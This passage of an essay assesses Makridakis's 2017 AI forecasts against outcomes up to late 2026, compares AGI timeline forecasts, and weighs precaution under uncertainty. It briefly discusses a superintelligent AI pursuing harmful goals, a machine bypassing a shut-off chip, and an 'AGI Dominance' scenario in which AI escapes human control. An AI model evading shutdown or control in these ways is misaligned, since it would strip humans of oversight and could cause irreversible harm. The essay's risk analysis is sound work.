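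He repeated and extended these forecasts in a five-part series that ran from 2017 to 2018 in *Foresight*, a journal for working forecasters. The later parts went beyond AI, and *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence, Part 5* (Makridakis, 2018) covered ten technological trends. His boldest addition was about blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no bank or registry has to. The journal's editor, Tashman (2017), reported in *Len Tashman Previews Fall 2017 Issue of Foresight* that Makridakis thought its implications might be greater than those of the Internet. Lawrence Vanston, a technology forecaster, disagreed with him about blockchain in a reply later included in Foresight's *Artificial Intelligence Guidebook*.

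### Halfway to 2037

By December 2026 nearly half of the twenty years had passed. Makridakis has again done some of the evaluation himself. In *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution*, drafted with help from the AI model Grok 3, Makridakis and Michailidis (2025) credit the 2017 paper with correctly anticipating AI's disruption of employment and business. They admit that it underestimated large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and power ChatGPT.

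That miss looks very much like the ones from 1995. Makridakis had expected machines to understand language and had put deep learning in his table, but he did not foresee ChatGPT, the product that would bring AI to the public. It reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. In the 2017 paper, he mentions OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, only in a passage about people who hoped the company would help keep AI under control.

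Two of his three forecasts for the 2020s, those on translation and deep learning, were close to true when he made them. Google said in 2016 that more than 500 million people were using its translation service. Deep learning was also well established, and he reported that Google had over 1,000 deep learning projects that year. Translation has improved enormously since then, but he forecast widespread use, which had mostly happened already.

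Self-driving cars are a real test of the forecast, and they have developed more slowly. In 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas. Makridakis and Michailidis give 2026 as the year "Level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere a person can, come into actual use. No car on sale in 2025 could do that. The deadline for the original forecast is the end of 2029.

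Software that writes software has improved faster. When Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed forecasters in April, the best models could complete programming tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half 80% of the time. The median expert gave a 50% chance that models would do the same for eight-hour tasks by 2030. By December, models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps less than 80% of the time. This supports his second reason for expecting AI's effects to be hard to predict.

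He was right not to name the leading firms. His four companies were still among the world's most valuable in 2025, but Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, is not in his tables of leading companies. The State of AI Report, which an investment firm publishes, found that no competitor had seriously weakened Nvidia's position by 2025.

Amazon, one of Makridakis's main examples, has not followed his forecast of smaller workforces. He pointed out that Walmart had eight times as many employees as Amazon but only 4.5 times the revenue, and thought it highly likely that the trend towards smaller workforces would continue. Amazon grew from 270,000 employees at the time to more than 1.5 million by the end of 2024, because it needed people to pack and deliver online orders.

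Mass unemployment has not arrived either. The American unemployment rate was about 4.5% when he published in the spring of 2017 and 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America (December 2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Hiring had stalled by then, and a national rate can hide losses in particular occupations, but it is still too early for Makridakis and Michailidis to count the disruption of employment as a correct forecast. Blockchain has remained mostly a technology for trading cryptocurrencies and is nowhere near as important as the Internet. Makridakis expected too much this time, after expecting too little of the Internet in 1995.

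Makridakis's forecast about innovation is the most doubtful of his AI forecasts. He wrote that none of the four qualities behind the digital firms' success could become part of an algorithm for at least twenty years. He also thought the writer Nick Jankel was probably right that computers would never create disruptive innovations. Jankel argued that creativity means breaking rules, which an algorithm cannot do.

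AI has since done something very similar in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, some of which bound to their targets in laboratory tests.

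These results refute the reason Makridakis accepted for thinking that machines could not innovate. They don't strictly refute what he said about firms, because proving a theorem is different from launching the iPhone, and no AI has yet founded a company like Google. But the forecast has little else to support it, and it still has eleven years to run.

It is too early to judge his date for human-level intelligence. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050, well after the 2030s, for AI that outperforms even strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century. But the same experts seem to have been too cautious about programming, and Makridakis's date looks more plausible now than it did in 2017.

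## What do the limits of forecasting imply for claims about superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". No such intellect has ever existed, so forecasters have no past errors to learn from. By Makridakis's general argument, they should therefore be very cautious in predicting when it will arrive and what it will do. In his 2017 paper, Makridakis describes four camps of opinion on the future of AI, reports three expert surveys, and ends with advice about catastrophic risk.

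### Optimists, pessimists, pragmatists and doubters

The optimists follow the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to match human intelligence around 2029. He expected a "Singularity" by 2045, after which no clear line would separate people from machines. In this future, people would change their genes to slow or reverse aging, connect their brains to the cloud and leave the work to robots.

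The pessimists' argument, which Makridakis takes mainly from a 2000 article by the computer scientist Bill Joy, is that machines make better decisions than people, so people hand over one decision after another until they are afraid to make their own. This could happen even if the machines aren't hostile. Makridakis uses driving as an example. If self-driving cars cause fewer accidents, governments will eventually ban human drivers, and after that it will be hard to object to computers running nuclear plants or economic policy. People might end up as the computers' pets. He also counts Bostrom as a pessimist, but doesn't explain Bostrom's main worry, which is that a superintelligent machine could pursue a goal harmful to people and be too capable for anyone to stop.

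The pragmatists, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and the journalist John Markoff, think people can keep control through regulation and by building machines that extend human abilities instead of copying them. They point to chess, where the best player at the time was supposedly a person with a laptop. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Their last resort is a shut-off chip in every thinking machine, which would work only if people noticed the danger in time and the machine could not bypass the chip.

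The doubters think that machines will never match human intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that formal rules cannot capture human expertise, and he mocked failed predictions by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon had said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty. Makridakis replies that both predictions came true late, or soon would, and puts the delays at 21 years and about a decade. Both figures are too low. Deep Blue proved the doubters wrong about chess when it beat the world champion in 1997, but that was 29 years after Simon's deadline. By 2017 his second prediction was more than 30 years overdue, so the doubters were right to distrust his dates.

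Makridakis is closest to the pragmatists. He rejects Dreyfus's view, though he accepts a narrower doubt about machine creativity. He won't say whether the future will be utopian or dystopian, but he does say that machines will eventually be at least as smart as people and "a serious competitor to the human race if left unchecked". Owen Davies, who introduced Makridakis's series in *Foresight*, recalls in *Commentary on Spyros Makridakis's article "Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence"* (2019) that he too placed Makridakis between the two extremes.

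### Three surveys of experts

Makridakis relies on experts for dates. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel surveyed people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked hundreds of AI experts about "high-level machine intelligence". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought the fears were exaggerated, asked about superintelligence.

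| Survey | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Barrat and Goertzel, 2009 or 2011 (the paper gives both dates) | 60 conference participants | AGI before 2030: 43%; 2030–2049: 25%; 2050–2099: 20%; after 2100: 10%; never: 2% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | Hundreds of AI experts | Median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance: 2022, 2040 and 2075 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 people, 41% of those asked | Superintelligence within 10 years: 0%; in 10–25 years: 7.5%; in more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |

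Makridakis notes that the first two surveys roughly agree with Kurzweil and that Kurzweil may have influenced the answers. He doesn't discount any of the three for experts' poor forecasting record, although he spent much of his career documenting that record and knew Tetlock's findings well.

There were other reasons to be cautious about these surveys. People who attend an AGI conference are likely to believe that AGI is coming, and Barrat and Goertzel let each respondent define it. Of their 60 respondents, 51 expected AGI to be good for humanity, and Makridakis generalizes this to "the majority of scientists". The most common answer in Etzioni's survey, "more than 25 years", covers both 26 years and 500. Only six of his 80 respondents expected superintelligence by about 2041.

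### Four claims about catastrophe

At the end of the paper, Makridakis says that AI risks "cannot be ignored" even though their probability "may be extremely small", because critics think the damage could be devastating. He also says that the dangers are well understood, that there is plenty of time to debate them, and that progress cannot be halted, which leaves preparation as the only rational choice. He does not compare these claims with his own work on unmeasurable uncertainty, and the comparison leads to conclusions he did not draw.

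A very small probability justifies action only if the possible loss is large enough to make up for it. If eight billion lives are at stake, a chance of one in 100,000 means an expected loss of 80,000 lives, while a chance of one in a billion means a loss of eight. The first would justify a large research program, but the second might not justify even a small one. But Makridakis and Taleb argued that nobody can know such probabilities for events without precedent, which would mean that calling the risk "extremely small" has no better support than calling it "quite large".

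The risk is still worth investigating, which is a weaker form of his conclusion. Nobody can show that the risk is negligible, but the same is true of any disaster someone might invent, so a risk worth investigating must also have a plausible way of happening. Makridakis himself describes part of how this one could happen when he forecasts that machines will probably come close to human intelligence by 2037.

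The claim that the dangers are well understood is harder to defend. No list of dangers can include unknown unknowns, and Makridakis's own list turned out to be incomplete. He and Michailidis admit that the 2017 paper overlooked the scale of the problems with AI bias and privacy, and neglected public resistance and rivalry between countries. People may also understand what could go wrong without knowing how likely it is or how to prevent it.

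Whether there is "plenty of time" depends on two unknown quantities, the time until dangerous AI arrives and the time it will take to make it safe. Makridakis forecast about twenty years for the first and gave no estimate for the second. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, five years after his paper came out. If he trusted their survey, he should have allowed for the possibility that there was very little time.

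His general work does not support the fourth claim either, because predicting whether governments and companies will stop or slow AI is a political forecast. The claim also leaves out the option of slowing AI down. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. They may not succeed, but they evidently think the speed can be changed.

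### What he has written since 2019

Makridakis published *Large Language Models: Their Success and Impact* with Fotios Petropoulos and Yanfei Kang in 2023. In 2025, he and Michailidis gave probabilities for four new scenarios. They gave a combined 70% to "Utopian Synergy", in which AGI helps to solve global problems and people share the benefits, and "Regulated Progress", in which international bodies supervise AGI. They gave 20% to "AGI Dominance", in which AGI escapes human control, and 10% to "Developmental Stagnation", in which AGI never arrives.

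Makridakis and Michailidis mention neither fat tails nor unknown unknowns. The probabilities they give the four futures they describe add up to 100%, which leaves none for any other future. They recommend scenario planning because AGI is so uncertain, but then predict that uncontrolled AGI could displace a billion workers by 2040, which is the kind of long-range social forecast Makridakis had taught people to distrust.

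The dates are also inconsistent. Their main table dates the Singularity, the point at which AGI surpasses human intelligence, to 2040, but in the text they cite a survey to say that superintelligence is unlikely before 2060. They report that Grok 3, which wrote the first draft, often made up references, especially recent ones. They don't say whether the probabilities came from Grok or were their own.

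Still, the paper shows that Makridakis takes the danger much more seriously than he did in 2017, when he wrote that the probability of catastrophe could be "extremely small" and that there was plenty of time. By 2025 he and Michailidis were calling for "urgent, coordinated action" and a global safety council modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their 20% for AGI Dominance covers mass unemployment and 10,000 wrong medical diagnoses a year as well as existential threats, so it is not a probability of extinction.

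Makridakis (2026) refers to AGI's "imminent arrival" in the abstract of *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. In *Oracle June 2026*, the International Institute of Forecasters (2026) calls the essay an honest and self-critical look at his earlier forecasts. Makridakis proposes in the essay that AGI could become humanity's "greatest partner" or "greatest peril". Six commentaries followed. Robert Fildes argued that there are more than two possibilities and that several barriers could slow AGI's spread, and Mostafa Bakr considered whether economies could absorb so much automated production. According to Foresight (2026), Makridakis replied at the end of the year and repeated his call to steer AGI responsibly.

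### How good have AI forecasts been?

Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

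The writer Benjamin Todd acknowledges that he also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI scored 94% by September of that year. AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were much further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind, among the hardest in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

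AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This caused some of his errors, although it resembles the damping that made forecasts more accurate in Makridakis's M Competitions.

The superforecasters' poor result also reverses the pattern in politics, where people selected for their forecasting record did better than professionals who knew more about the subject. In 2022, superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that figure and warns that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, long horizons or events unlike those of the past.

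Forecasters did better over shorter periods than Todd's list suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the median forecasts for 2025, which were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low.

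These forecasts easily beat the baseline forecast of "no change". The OSWorld score started at 24.5%, so "no change" would have missed by 48 points, while the forecasters missed by 13. That counts against any claim that nobody can forecast AI at all. But the test scores rose together for largely the same reasons, so ten forecasts that are too low may reflect little more than one mistake about the speed of progress.

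Some longer-range forecasts have also done well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a story about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the first four. Many people write such stories, so one may come true by luck, as with the fund managers. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues did well again with *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as they described. Two good results are better evidence than one, but the second covers only a year and a half.

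All of these forecasts have short horizons, and most are about what AI can do. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, but a simple forecast of no change would have been right about that too.

### 2027 or 2050?

Forecasts of human-level AI still differ by more than twenty years. The experts and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AGI around mid-century. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the combined forecast of nearly 2,000 people puts the first general AI system in 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect automated AI researchers as early as 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded.

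| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median), if it happens by 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median), if it happens by 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030, with a range of 2028–2036 |
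| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Probably 2027, without a major deliberate slowdown |

The headline date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. If it happens, there is a 25% chance that it will be by 2039 and a 50% chance that it will be by 2050. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The experts are therefore less confident about 2050 than the headline suggests, but they take an arrival in the 2030s seriously.

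The gap exists partly because the forecasts are about different milestones. An AI company could replace its researchers long before anyone sells a system that outperforms strong lawyers and accountants at a reasonable price. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The experts' forecasts are far from that, so part of the gap is real disagreement.

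Both sides' forecasts are hard to trust. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% success, programming tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A new model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Since the experts underestimated progress over the next eight months, they may also be too cautious about the next 25 years.

Lifland and colleagues have changed their minds quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later they moved the dates much earlier. The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone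 had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

METR would not have been surprised by a total research speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is the same, AI alone could be making research about 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast. A forecast that depends so heavily on that figure should have a wide range.

### Does an unknown date call for caution?

The poor record of long-range forecasts is not evidence that superintelligence is far off, though people sometimes use it as a reason not to worry. Someone who says that forecasters can't predict AGI but plans as though it won't arrive for fifty years is also relying on a forecast. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* making a similar point, that technology bosses' claims about AI deserve attention even from people who think those claims are probably wrong.

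Preparation also takes time. If a reliable safeguard takes ten years to develop and work starts in 2030, it will be ready in 2040. By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that AGI will arrive before then. A government could reasonably refuse to take that risk without believing that AGI is likely in the 2030s.

Sceptics can reply that someone can be right about the direction of change without knowing when it will happen or how it will affect society. Makridakis's 1995 forecast was right about computers but missed the companies and products that changed people's lives. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn against assuming that a "normal" technology must be predictable. A government that prepared in 2017 for the dangers on Makridakis's list would have spent its money on unemployment and neglected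 AI bias and surveillance.

This is a good argument against expensive plans that depend on a single future, but a much weaker one against measures that would help in many possible futures. Think Tank Weekly's summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organization RAND, recommends such measures, including technical expertise in government, better tests of AI models, and responses agreed in advance and triggered by certain warning signs. Makridakis gives similar advice about earthquakes and recessions.

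The harder dispute is about measures that would slow AI down, because they would also delay its benefits. In 2017 Makridakis cited Etzioni's view that it would be a pity to give up AI's great advantages because of unsubstantiated fears. That view puts the burden of proof on people who fear AI. Taleb's rule for the climate puts the burden on those who disturb natural systems. Applied to AI, it would require developers to show that their systems were safe, but Makridakis doesn't apply it that way in the 2017 paper.

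Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to delay superintelligence or to go ahead with it, since AI's benefits are as hard to predict as its dangers. It matters more whether a mistake can be reversed. If developers wait five years and AI turns out to be safe, most of its benefits will still be available, although some people will have died of diseases that it could have cured. If they don't wait and people permanently lose control of AI, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
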